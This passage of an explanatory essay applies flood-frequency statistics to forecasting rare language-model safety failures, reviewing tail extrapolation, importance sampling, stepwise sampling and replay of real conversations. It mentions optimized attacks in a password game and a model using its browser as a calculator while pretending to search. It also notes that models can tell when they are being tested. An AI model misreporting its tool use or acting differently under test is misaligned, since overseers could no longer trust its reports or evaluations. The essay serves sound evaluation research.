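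If the scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one query in 100,000 scores more than 8.5 standard deviations above the mean. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation puts the one-in-100,000 level at only 4.3 standard deviations, and implies that only about one query in 10^17 scores above 8.5. This also explains why the log-normal fit did much worse on behavior frequency than on worst-query risk. A fit that moderately underestimates the level reached by rare queries can enormously underestimate how often queries pass a given level.

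Averaging the forecasts from many samples shows how much of the error is noise. For behavior frequency in the misuse tests, averaging cut the Gumbel-tail method's error from 0.80 to 0.38, but it cut the log-normal fit's error only from 3.7 to 3.5. So most of the log-normal error was bias, which more data would not remove. But a developer usually has just one sample and can't average out the noise.

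### "Slightly more extrapolation"

None of these experiments extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would mean generating a billion queries. Jones and colleagues argue that the method should still work at that scale, since it needs only slightly more extrapolation on a log-log plot. In a summary for Anthropic, they compare the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict the temperature further down.

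Their results offer some support. With 1,000 prompts, the average error did not grow between forecasts for 10,000 queries (1.29) and 90,000 (1.21). But the averages for the largest deployments are noisy, because there were only enough queries for one split per substance and model. In the test of query-writing models, the forecasts tended to be too high, and more so for longer extrapolations.

"Slightly" also understates how far the line is extended. With 1,000 prompts, the ten highest scores span one order of magnitude, from one query in 100 to one in 1,000. A forecast for 90,000 queries extends the line by about two more orders of magnitude, and a forecast for a billion extends it by six.

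The bigger worry is that some kinds of query may be too rare to appear reliably in the experiments but still appear often in a much larger deployment. A kind that makes up one in 100,000 queries would almost certainly be missing from a sample of 1,000, and would have a 41 percent chance of being missing from a deployment of 90,000. In a billion queries it would appear about 10,000 times. The experiments could not have shown how such queries affect the forecast, just as the annual peaks on Klemes's invented river could not show what would happen once the lake upstream filled. The comparison with a lake's temperature has the same weakness. In summer, many lakes have a warm surface layer above much colder water, so extrapolating from surface readings alone would give badly wrong temperatures for the water below.

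Jones and colleagues also acknowledge that they give no uncertainty intervals and that their sampled and deployment queries always come from the same distribution. Real attackers change their queries in response to the model, and users find new uses for it. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast during deployment, when a developer can update it with real queries.

### Tests on other models

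*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on eleven openly available models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, using 85,601 real user prompts labeled toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The risk was the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. Forecasts from samples of 44 prompts were too low for every model. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the typical error ranged from a factor of 5 to a factor of 246, with no clear trend by model size.

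This test is harsher than the original because its samples were less than half as large as the smallest that Jones and colleagues used. Quoting each model's error at its worst deployment size also exaggerates the typical error. The direction of the errors is still striking, because the original forecasts were more often too high.

To explain such differences, Schwarzer and Niekum divide the error into three parts:

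forecast − actual score = rank error + curvature error − effect of missing inputs

The rank error exists even if the tail is straight. It comes from the plotting position. Jones and colleagues do not state their formula, but from their graph it appears to be rank/(m + 1), the same as for the Moose River. Benson favored this formula because it gives the correct average exceedance probability. However, the line uses the logarithm of that probability, and on average the top score belongs further out on the logarithmic scale than the formula puts it, so the line rises too steeply. For a hundredfold extrapolation from ten scores, the average forecast equals the expected worst query in a deployment 4.6 times as large as the real one. The bias increases with the length of the extrapolation, which may explain why the original forecasts tended to be too high.

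A plotting formula that Irving Gringorten published in 1963 for Gumbel-distributed data removes most of this bias, and Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove all of it. Neither removes the noise, so a forecast from 44 prompts to 891 queries on a perfectly straight tail still has a typical error equivalent to misjudging the deployment's size by a factor of about 14.

Curvature makes forecasts too low for heavy tails and too high for light ones. Forecasts of the probability that the smallest Qwen3 model would begin its reply with an offensive word were too low on average when extrapolated from 1,000 prompts to 10,000, but about right from 5,000 to 50,000. Forecasts of reply length and of an automatic toxicity rating were too high from 5,000 to 50,000, apparently because those scores were approaching a ceiling. A developer therefore can't assume that a method validated on one behavior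 will err in the same direction on another.

Forecasts are usually too low when the sample is missing kinds of input that appear in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum showed this with a game in which a model must keep a password secret. Optimized attacks made up 0.32 percent of the prompts, so a sample of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 60. When the samples contained only the mildest kind of attack and the deployments contained all the others, the typical error grew to a factor of about 5,000, and 67 of 70 forecasts were too low. The optimized attacks are like summer storms missing from a record of winter floods.

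Their proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model so that its most dangerous queries lie close to the line that a small sample would give. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut the squared error by a factor of about 3.

Training a model to match its forecasts can make its behavior worse. In an early version without safeguards, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. In the first attempt on the toxic prompts, the models' replies degenerated into asterisks. Schwarzer and Niekum recommend checking trained models with measurements not used in training.

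### Predicting success over repeated attempts

A related problem arises when someone tries the same request many times. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k, where a success may be a solved math problem or a broken safeguard. For one problem with a success probability of p per attempt, the chance of failing every time is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. But when averaged over many problems, this chance often falls much more slowly, as a power of k. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, a later critique by Singh and Singh, credits *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) with explaining that enough problems are very hard, with p close to zero, to dominate the average as k grows.

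*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) identifies several faults in the obvious forecasting method, which is to plot success against the number of attempts, k, on logarithmic axes and extend the line. The points on the plot all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and their variances differ. The line can also follow a term that dominates only when k is small. Suppose the failure rate is 0.9/k + 0.01/k^0.1. At 10 attempts, the first term makes up 92 percent of the total. At 1,000 attempts, the first term is only 0.0009, and the second brings the total to 0.0059. A forecaster who followed the first term would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of more than six.

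Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter distribution between 0 and 1, and fit it directly to the counts of successes. They also make more attempts at the hardest problems. They tested forecasts for up to 1,000 attempts per problem against existing records of 10,000 attempts on each. Their forecasts were the most accurate, while the straight-line forecasts sometimes put the success rate above 100 percent. They could not measure probabilities below about one in 10,000, and they say the largest developers need to forecast several orders of magnitude further.

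Singh and Singh (2026) proved in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that testing more problems can't remove such forecasts' dependence on the assumed distribution. If a model attempts each problem once and succeeds on half of them, it might have a 50 percent success rate on every problem, or it might always solve half the problems and never solve the rest. The share of problems still unsolved after two attempts would be 25 percent in the first case and 50 percent in the second. In general, if p is the success rate on a problem, n attempts per problem determine the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n, but the failure rate after k attempts depends on powers up to p^k.

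This uncertainty varied widely across the four cases that Singh and Singh examined. With 16 attempts per problem, the highest failure rate after 1,000 attempts that was consistent with the data was 1.5 times the lowest in one case and over 2,600 times the lowest in another. With 64 attempts, the ranges for two models tested on the same set of competition math problems shrank to about 3 percent.

They also found that the beta distribution underestimated the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85 on a set of 127 school math problems. The model solved each of 126 problems in more than 20 percent of attempts, but solved the other one in only 13 of 10,000 attempts. Almost all failures after 1,000 attempts came from that one problem, while the other 126 largely determined the fitted curve.

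Singh and Singh want forecasters who fit a distribution to report the range that the data allow alongside the fitted curve's forecast. Jones and colleagues mostly avoid this limit because they calculate p from the model's output probabilities instead of counting successes. But their forecast for the most dangerous of n queries still depends on a tail that m prompts can't determine.

### Forecasts that assume less

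The simplest alternative is to multiply the average failure rate by the number of queries, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does. Nine failures in 9,000 answers would imply a million failures in a billion queries. This method requires no assumption about the tail. But if testing found no failures, the forecast would be zero, which is unjustified because the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/m under the 3/m rule.

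*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) works directly from the sampled elicitation probabilities. If a fraction F of sampled queries have a probability at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is

1 − F^n

The test used 30 percent of 7,725 queries to forecast the other 70 percent, an extrapolation ratio of about 2.3. That is close to the hydrologists' old limit of twice the record length. The formula can't extrapolate much further, because F is 1 and the forecast risk is zero for any threshold above the highest sampled probability.

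*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives its straight-line extrapolations 95 percent bands that widen with distance. The bands don't account for curvature, so they can be too narrow. The standard error of a Gumbel fit has a similar limitation, because it covers sampling error but not the error from choosing the wrong distribution. Other researchers steer sampling towards failures instead of extrapolating from ordinary samples, as Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues do in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026).

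## Measuring rare model failures without extrapolating

The Gumbel-tail method relies on an assumption about how a line continues beyond the sampled prompts. The alternative is to make rare events happen more often, observe them, and then correct the count. Climate scientists do this with simulated weather, and in 2026 several research groups did it with language models. Their methods estimate far smaller probabilities than ordinary testing can. But most of these probabilities are for a single prompt or for prompts that no user wrote, and a developer needs to know how often the model will fail in real use.

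### Simulated storms and heat waves

Hydrologists can simulate floods that no gauge has recorded by first simulating the weather that causes them. A climate model or a statistical weather generator supplies thousands of years of rain and snow. A rainfall-runoff model then calculates how much of the water soaks into the soil, how much stays in snow and lakes, and how much reaches the river. The hydrologist ranks the simulated annual peaks just like measured ones. Taylor's 1,040 years on the Meuse came from such a chain of models. Simulation is especially useful to dam owners, who want estimates for floods far rarer than any record can support. A runoff model can also include a process that the record doesn't show, such as the effect of Klemes's upstream lake, if the hydrologist knows the lake is there.

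Simulating ordinary years is a slow way to study rare events, because almost none of those years contain one. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, say that an accurate estimate takes a simulation at least ten times as long as the return period, or 100,000 years for a 10,000-year event. They propose concentrating computing time on simulations already heading towards an extreme. They tested this on week-long heat waves in France and the US Midwest. Their climate model was simple enough to run 50,000 times, and those runs gave them a reliable answer to check the method against.

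They started 400 simulations on July 2. From mid-July, they used an AI weather model every five days to forecast how hot each simulation would be in the first week of August. They copied the simulations with the hottest forecasts, changed the copies slightly so that they would drift apart, and stopped many of the cooler ones. Each copy counted for less in the final tally, so if a simulation became four copies, each would count about a quarter as much.

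This gave accurate return periods up to 50,000 years, the limit of the check, while 400 ordinary simulations were accurate only up to about 50 years. Lancelin and colleagues also fitted a tail distribution to 400 ordinary samples, as a hydrologist would, and repeated the fit on 100 different sets of samples. The right answer lay within the range of these fits. But for return periods of around 10,000 years, the range was up to four times as wide as with the new method. (The comparison is slightly generous, because the AI forecaster had learned from another 100 simulated years.)

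The method depends on knowing which simulations to copy. When the researchers copied the ones that were already hot, the estimates leveled off at return periods beyond about 100 years. This happened only because July temperature is a poor predictor of an August heat wave, but it looked like a natural upper limit on heat waves. Choosing simulations with a poor predictor can therefore produce an underestimate that looks reliable.

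The probabilities also describe weather in the climate model, and Lancelin and colleagues did not test how closely the model's rare heat waves match real ones. Language model developers have an advantage because they can run the model itself instead of a simplified copy, but they have to simulate its users.

### Importance sampling

If a model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt once in 10,000 times, a tester who asks 500 times has a 95 percent chance of seeing no harmful answers. Importance sampling makes harmful answers easier to observe by drawing from an altered model that produces them more often, then weighting each answer to correct for the alteration.

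Let P(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, and Q(x) the probability that the altered model gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. With k answers drawn from the altered model, the estimate is

p ≈ (1/k) Σ h(x_i) × P(x_i)/Q(x_i)

This weighting is exactly right on average, because the altered model produces answer x with probability Q(x), and multiplying by P(x)/Q(x) leaves P(x). A tester with access to the model can calculate both probabilities, because a language model assigns a probability to each word it might write next, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words.

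If the altered model gives the harmful answer 20 percent of the time, each harmful answer has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. Out of 500 answers, about 100 will be harmful, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500, which is 1 in 10,000. Its standard error is about 9 percent of the true value. Direct sampling would need 1.25 million answers to be as precise.

The method can mislead when the altered model rarely gives a particular harmful answer. Suppose that the original model also gives a second harmful answer 9 times in 10,000, but the altered model gives it only once in 10,000. The true total is then 1 in 1,000. With 500 answers, the tester will most likely never see the second kind, and will report 1 in 10,000 with a small standard error. If the second kind does appear once, its weight of 9 raises the estimate to 18 times the true rate. These rare overestimates make the method right on average,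 even though almost all estimates are ten times too low.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues built their altered models by steering. They measured the average difference between the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples, then added some of that difference to its activity as it wrote. Too much steering makes the altered model's answers unlike the original's, which leads to extreme weights. To limit this, they let the steered model write only the first few words in some versions, or blended its word probabilities with the original's. They used a tenth of the queries to pick the combination that seemed likely to give the most precise estimates.

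They tested this on five openly available models and 313 harmful requests, none of which used a jailbreak. The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. But at that probability, 10,000 ordinary answers contain only about one failure, so the benchmark is rough, and nobody has checked the much smaller estimates.

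Repeating the same requests also revealed many failures. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, answered only 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully when it always chose the likeliest next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The automatic judge may have wrongly flagged some of these answers. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 on average would flag at least one answer for 63 percent of requests even if every answer were harmless.

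Each of these probabilities applies to a single prompt, and a small change of wording can change it enormously. For the model Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate rose from 2 in 10,000 for one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes to 45 percent for the most dangerous of 25 rewordings, all meant to be innocent paraphrases. Angell and colleagues conclude that an estimate for a single query is a poor guide to a model's behavior in use.

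A developer could average such estimates over thousands of sampled prompts. That would remove most of the uncertainty about the answers, but the sample could still miss rare kinds of prompt.

Another version of importance sampling edits the model's answers and leaves the model unchanged. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a small model that writes children's stories, to estimate how often the model produces text that is very hard to read. A program repeatedly cut a story at a random point, had the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected the result by a rule that made difficult text more common by a known factor. The prompt again stayed fixed. The researchers chose readability because it is simple to measure, so the work demonstrates the technique but does not test any safety failure.

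The technique can also sample more of the inputs that are likely to cause failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a method that learns which kinds of benchmark question a model tends to get wrong, asks more of those, and reweights the results to correct for the oversampling. Plain sampling would take about 10 million questions to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10 percent. The method's estimate covers a range of questions instead of one, but it depends on how common the benchmark's designers made each kind.

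### Lower bounds that are certain

An importance sampling estimate can be too high or too low. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate a lower bound on the true probability.

Nazeri and colleagues treat all possible answers to a prompt as a tree. Each branch is a possible next word, to which the model assigns a probability. Suppose an answer becomes harmful after three words, whose probabilities are 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5. Their product is 0.001, so at least one answer in 1,000 is harmful, whatever the other branches contain. Each further harmful branch the search finds raises this lower bound. The search can use any rule of thumb to decide where to look, because a bad rule only makes the bound lower than it could have been. To find promising branches, they used a direction in the model's internal activity, much like the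 one used for steering.

The guarantee covers one prompt, one set of sampling settings and one definition of harm. In three of the four experiments, an answer counted as harmful if it contained a word from a short list, a test that can also flag harmless answers.

The lower bounds ranged from about 4 in 10^34 to about 1 in a million, apart from two cases where the search found nothing. For one question about making an explosive, put to Llama 3.2 3B at a normal level of randomness, the lower bound was about 4 in 10 million. Ordinary sampling with the same amount of generated text gave a 95 percent interval with an upper limit of 5 percent, more than 100,000 times the lower bound. The upper limits were so high because 1,000 word fragments were enough for only about 10 to 100 complete answers. More sampling would lower them only slowly, following the 3/m rule.

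A guaranteed upper bound on the risk would be much harder to get, because any unexplored branch might be harmful. To prove that the risk is below one in a million, the search would have to cover branches with 99.9999 percent of the total probability. The method can therefore show that a model isn't perfectly safe on a prompt, but not that it is safe enough. It also needs access to the model's internals. Each experiment took only about an hour on a single high-end graphics processor, but covered just one question.

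### Reaching the tail in steps

A flood above the 1,000-year level has to pass the 10-year and 100-year levels first. The chance of each step is easy to estimate, if there are enough floods that got as far as the step before. In general, if F₁, F₂ and so on up to F_m are increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, then

P(F_m) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(F_m given F_(m−1))

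The yearly probability of a 1,000-year flood is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1. The first factor is the chance that a year's largest flood exceeds the 10-year level, the second is the chance that a flood above that level also exceeds the 100-year level, and the third is the chance that a flood above the 100-year level also exceeds the 1,000-year level. Someone testing a model can generate more prompts like the ones that came closest to failure, but a hydrologist has to wait for more years with floods above the 10-year level.

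Eshra and colleagues did this for two failures that waste computing power: replies that run to at least 20,000 tokens (word fragments) and replies that repeat themselves endlessly. For long replies, they generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 100 with the longest replies. The shortest of these replies set the first threshold. They then made small random changes to the 100 prompts, rejecting any change that shortened the reply to below the threshold, until they had 1,000 prompts again. The 100 with the longest replies set the next threshold, and they repeated the process.

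For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. Of the prompts that passed the third threshold, 33.5 percent reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The procedure used 3,700 replies. The same number of ordinary prompts would have produced about one reply that long on average.

The researchers tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4, and reached the target failure in every case they tried. Some cases took as few as 200 replies, but the researchers stopped at 200 only when at least a tenth of the replies had already failed. Rarer failures took 1,900 to 3,700 replies. In four cases they compared the results with direct sampling, and the averages of repeated runs agreed with it. They do not claim accuracy for much smaller probabilities.

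All of these probabilities refer to an artificial set of prompts. To make each prompt, the researchers draw 200 random numbers and convert them into 40 tokens based on how a small "surrogate" language model arranges its vocabulary. The resulting prompts are unlikely to resemble anything a user would type. Changing the surrogate changed the estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For example, Nemotron-Nano-9B gave an overlong reply to 54.5 percent of prompts with one surrogate and 0.9 percent with another.

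A fixed surrogate allows comparisons between models, since every model faces the same prompts, but the results depend on the surrogate. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning was 1.2 times as likely as Qwen3.8-27B to repeat itself with one surrogate, and 7 times as likely with another. Eshra and colleagues say that their figures are not estimates of how often failures happen in deployment.

The stepwise approach also needs a measure of how close a reply came to failure. Length works for long replies, since 8,000 tokens is closer to 20,000 than 800 is. A refusal doesn't show how close the model came to failing, although the prompt's elicitation probability might. The steps can also steer the search toward the wrong cases, as they did for the July temperatures. If the worst failures come from a kind of prompt that none of the first 1,000 resembles, small changes to the most promising prompts may never produce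 that kind.

### Repeating a benchmark

A much simpler approach is to ask a model the same questions many times. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Keita Broadwater took 90 prompts from a safety benchmark, five from each of 18 risk categories, and had each model answer every prompt 100 times to measure the failure rate. The method then multiplies this rate by the number of queries.

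The result depends heavily on what counts as a failure. These are the rates for two models, per 100,000 answers:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
| Harmful answers and missing refusals | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
| Harmful answers, missing refusals and gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

Gemma is worse by every definition, but its disadvantage ranges from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 11.

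The 9,000 answers per model also contain less information than 9,000 answers to different prompts, just as 20 gauges hit by the same storm contain less information than 20 independent ones. Suppose that a model always fails on 5 percent of prompts and never on the rest. With 90 prompts, the estimated failure rate has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, no matter how often the tester repeats them. With 9,000 different prompts it would be 0.23. (For comparisons between temperature settings, Broadwater allows for this by resampling whole prompts.)

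The bigger problem is that the formula multiplies the real number of queries by a failure rate measured on prompts that the benchmark's designers chose because they are risky. At 5.4 percent, a billion queries would produce 54 million harmful answers. If only one real query in 1,000 is like those in the benchmark, the number falls to 54,000, plus any failures from the other queries. The developer can't learn from the benchmark what share of real queries resemble its prompts, and has to look at real traffic to find out.

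### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has that traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, removed the last reply, and had the new model write another. An automatic grader then checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as sexual content or lying about using a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast for the new model, so there is no need to fit a tail. After the release, the researchers ran the same grader on the new model's real conversations.

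OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes, though they improved the simulation after the model's release. The paper gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, which is far smaller than the errors of most of the tail forecasts for language models. But the failures it forecast were also much more common, typically occurring between once and a hundred times per 100,000 replies.

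It is fairer to compare the simulation with another method of forecasting the same rates, such as OpenAI's usual safety tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the usual tests 7 times.

The simulation did not clearly predict failure rates better than assuming they would stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecast was closer to the actual rate in 11 of 20 categories, but it was no more accurate overall. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. This subset puts the no-change forecast at a disadvantage, because that forecast misses all of those changes by definition, and a developer can't know beforehand which categories will be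 in it. Still, a developer can't use a no-change forecast to learn in advance that a new model is worse.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of the error to differences between the simulated system and the real one. When they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, the rate was still wrong. They estimate that without such differences between the systems, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. As with a bad rating curve on a river, more data of the same kind would not have reduced this error.

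Realistic conversations also help because models can often tell when someone is testing them, and may then behave differently. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it recognized nearly all the conventional ones. It labeled only 5.1 percent of the simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4 percent for real conversations.

This method comes closest to measuring real use, but it relies on last month's conversations. The researchers left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data. In a typical category, the failure rate also drifted more while a single model was in service than it differed between one model and the next. Some of that drift came from OpenAI's own adjustments, but it is a problem for anyone assuming stationarity. When the researchers replayed public conversations from 2023 and 2024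 instead of recent ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44.

Replaying conversations doesn't make failures more frequent, so like any other direct count, it becomes imprecise for very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit at about one failure in 200,000 messages, which would still mean 5,000 failures in a billion. Misbehavior of a kind that nobody has thought to look for must be more common than that to be detected. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automatic audit would notice a new kind if it occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 real replies. A new kind was very likely to reach ten only if its true rate was at least 1 in 35,000, which would produce about 20 cases on average. The audit found no new kind in GPT-5.4's traffic, but it could easily have missed one that occurred in 1 in 100,000 replies.

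A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has a 90 percent chance of not appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest, but had not yet tried, replaying suspicious conversations more often and correcting for the oversampling, which would be importance sampling on real traffic. Even then, old conversations would provide little evidence about failures that depend on a tool the earlier model didn't have.

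## Applying flood experience to a few thousand prompts and a billion queries

Replaying real conversations gives usable estimates for failures that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages. Developers still have to extrapolate to estimate rarer failures. One worked forecast shows which of its results they could rely on, and comparing it with flood estimation on rivers shows which practices would improve it.

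### One forecast, worked through

Suppose a developer measures elicitation probabilities on 1,000 prompts. One prompt in 100 has a probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. If the model answered each prompt once, the test would almost certainly show no failures.

At one in 100, −ln p is 13.8. At one in 1,000 it is 9.21, which is two thirds as much. The Gumbel-tail method assumes that each further tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by two thirds again. In other words, −ln p falls as n^(−0.176), since the base-10 logarithm of 2/3 is −0.176. A billion queries are six tenfold steps beyond 1,000, so

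−ln p = 9.21 × (2/3)^6 = 0.81

and p is e^(−0.81), or 0.45. According to this forecast, the most dangerous of a billion queries will produce the failure almost half the time.

The same line gives the frequency of queries with a probability above 50 percent. At 50 percent, −ln p is 0.693, which is 9.21 divided by 13.3. The line reaches that value at

n = 1,000 × 13.3^(1/0.176)

or about one query in 2.4 billion.

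Both answers depend on an exponent estimated from ten scores, and even an efficient estimate from so few has a standard error of about 1/√10, or 32 percent. The tail may also curve, and the shape parameter estimated from ten scores has a standard error of about 0.3. The table varies the exponent and the shape separately. In every row, one query in 1,000 has a failure probability of at least 10^−4. In the rows with a different shape, one in 100 also has a failure probability of at least 10^−6, as in the original fit. The last column gives the expected number of failures from the most dangerous 0.1 percent of queries if the model answers each of a billion queries once.

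| Assumed tail | Worst query in a billion | Queries above 50 percent | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, exponent 0.176 | 0.45 | 1 in 2.4 billion | 1,200 |
| Exponent 32 percent lower | 0.17 | 1 in 2.4 trillion | 500 |
| Exponent 32 percent higher | 0.69 | 1 in 68 million | 2,600 |
| Shape −0.1 | 0.06 | None | 600 |
| Shape +0.1 | 0.97 | 1 in 4.4 million | 3,100 |
| Shape −0.3 | 0.002 | None | 270 |
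| Shape +0.3 | Over 0.99 | 1 in 120,000 | 17,000 |

When only the exponent changes, the worst-query risk varies by a factor of four, but the frequency of queries above 50 percent varies by a factor of 35,000, because the line is shallow. The worst-query forecast is the line's height at a billion queries, and its error is limited because a probability can't go above 1. The frequency forecast depends on how far along the line the risk reaches 50 percent, and on a shallow line a small error in height becomes a large error in distance. The exponent appears in the formula as 1/0.176, so a slightly lower value adds several powers of ten to the number of queries needed to reach 50 percent. Flood estimates behave the same way. At Kerrville, a modest difference in flow made a much larger difference to the return period.

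The expected number of failures varies least of the three answers, by a factor of about five when the exponent changes and about 60 across the whole table. On the straight line, about 70 percent of these failures come from queries between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000, which have elicitation probabilities from 0.01 percent to about 2 percent. In every row, more than 85 percent come from queries more common than one in a million. To estimate the count, a developer therefore needs the extrapolated tail to be accurate over about three orders of magnitude beyond the sample, which is roughly the longest extrapolation that Jones and colleagues tested.

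If even one failure would be a disaster, the choice between these rows hardly matters. The lowest expected number of failures is 270, so at least one is practically certain under all seven assumptions.

All of this assumes that the 1,000 prompts include every important kind of query. If the sample missed a kind that makes up one query in 100,000 and causes a failure half the time, the forecast would leave out 5,000 failures in a billion queries, about four times the straight-line total.

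The upward bias that Schwarzer and Niekum found in such fits adds another error. For ten scores and a ratio of a million, their formula implies that the average forecast on a perfectly straight tail would match the worst query expected in 86 billion queries instead of one billion. In the example, this bias has about the same effect as raising the exponent by 32 percent.

### How the assumptions compare

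| | River gauge | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Getting more data | One annual peak a year | As many prompts as the developer can afford |
| Independence | Years share climate phases, and gauges share storms | The developer can draw prompts at random |
| Near misses | Every peak has a size | Output probabilities measure them, but only for an exact answer |
| Checking a forecast | Decades | Days, up to the largest affordable test |
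| Extrapolation ratio | Usually 2 to 25 | 330,000 from 3,000 prompts to a billion queries, like a 17-million-year flood from 50 years |
| Response to weak points | None | Users search for prompts that work |
| Stationarity | Climate and channel change, usually over decades | Developers replace models within months |
| Mixed populations | Snowmelt, summer storms, hurricanes | Ordinary use, attacks, new tools |
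| Measuring extremes | Rating curve | Automatic grader |

The developer's biggest advantage is the ability to generate more data. Jones and colleagues generated 1.9 million queries for their misuse tests, so a test of a million prompts is realistic. The developer in the example could then fit the line to the 1,000 highest scores. The standard error of the exponent would fall from 32 to 3 percent, and the worst-query forecast would range from 0.42 to 0.47 instead of 0.17 to 0.69. The standard error of the shape would fall from about 0.3 to 0.03. The extrapolation ratio would fall from a million to 1,000, an improvement that a hydrologist with a 50-year record would have to wait 50,000 years to match.

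Drawing prompts at random from past traffic also avoids the dependence that makes 30 consecutive years a poor sample of a river. But the answers may not be fully independent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* warns that server conditions can link repeated answers and make the usual intervals too narrow. Agents that work through long tasks are a harder case, because an early mistake affects each later step. Sampling one step at a time would miss failures that build up across steps.

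Output probabilities let a developer measure near misses that no ordinary test would show, but the probability of one harmful sentence leaves out every other way of saying the same thing. Suppose that 100 different wordings of the harmful answer are equally likely on every prompt in the example. The true probabilities of a harmful answer are then 10^−4 at one query in 100 and 10^−2 at one in 1,000. A line through those values predicts that the worst of a billion queries has a 0.93 probability of producing a harmful answer, rather than the 0.45 predicted from one wording. The two lines can't both be right, because if the tail is straight for one wording, it is curved for all 100 combined. A developer who cares about harmful answers in general should therefore test whether the line holds for all of them together, and not only for one sentence.

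Model developers can check their forecasts by running and scoring more queries, as far as their budget allows, which is unusual for this kind of statistics. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review of the field, calls it extremely difficult in practice to evaluate how well a method extrapolates, and argues that theory should therefore play the main role in judging new methods. Hydrologists have mostly had to accept this difficulty.

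The other differences between floods and model failures are harder to remove by spending money. Users, unlike rivers, can search for ways to cause a failure. If one of them finds a query that succeeds 45 percent of the time and posts it online, 10,000 people trying it once each would produce about 4,500 failures. That is almost four times the straight-line forecast, which assumes that every query is drawn independently. The worst-query forecast is still useful when people adapt in this way, because it suggests how effective the best available prompt is likely to be, but the expected number of failures could be far too low.

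Models also change much faster than most rivers. Williams and colleagues used data from four OpenAI models released or in service between August 2025 and March 2026. Old prompts can be reused on a new model, but the old elicitation probabilities describe a model that fewer and fewer people are using. The mix of queries changes too, and a close resemblance between new and old traffic gives little reassurance about the tail. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of inputs can be arbitrarily similar by standard measures and still have worst cases that are arbitrarily far apart, if the deployment is large enough. The invented kind of query that makes up one in 100,000 is an example, since it would hardly change any average.

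### Grader error

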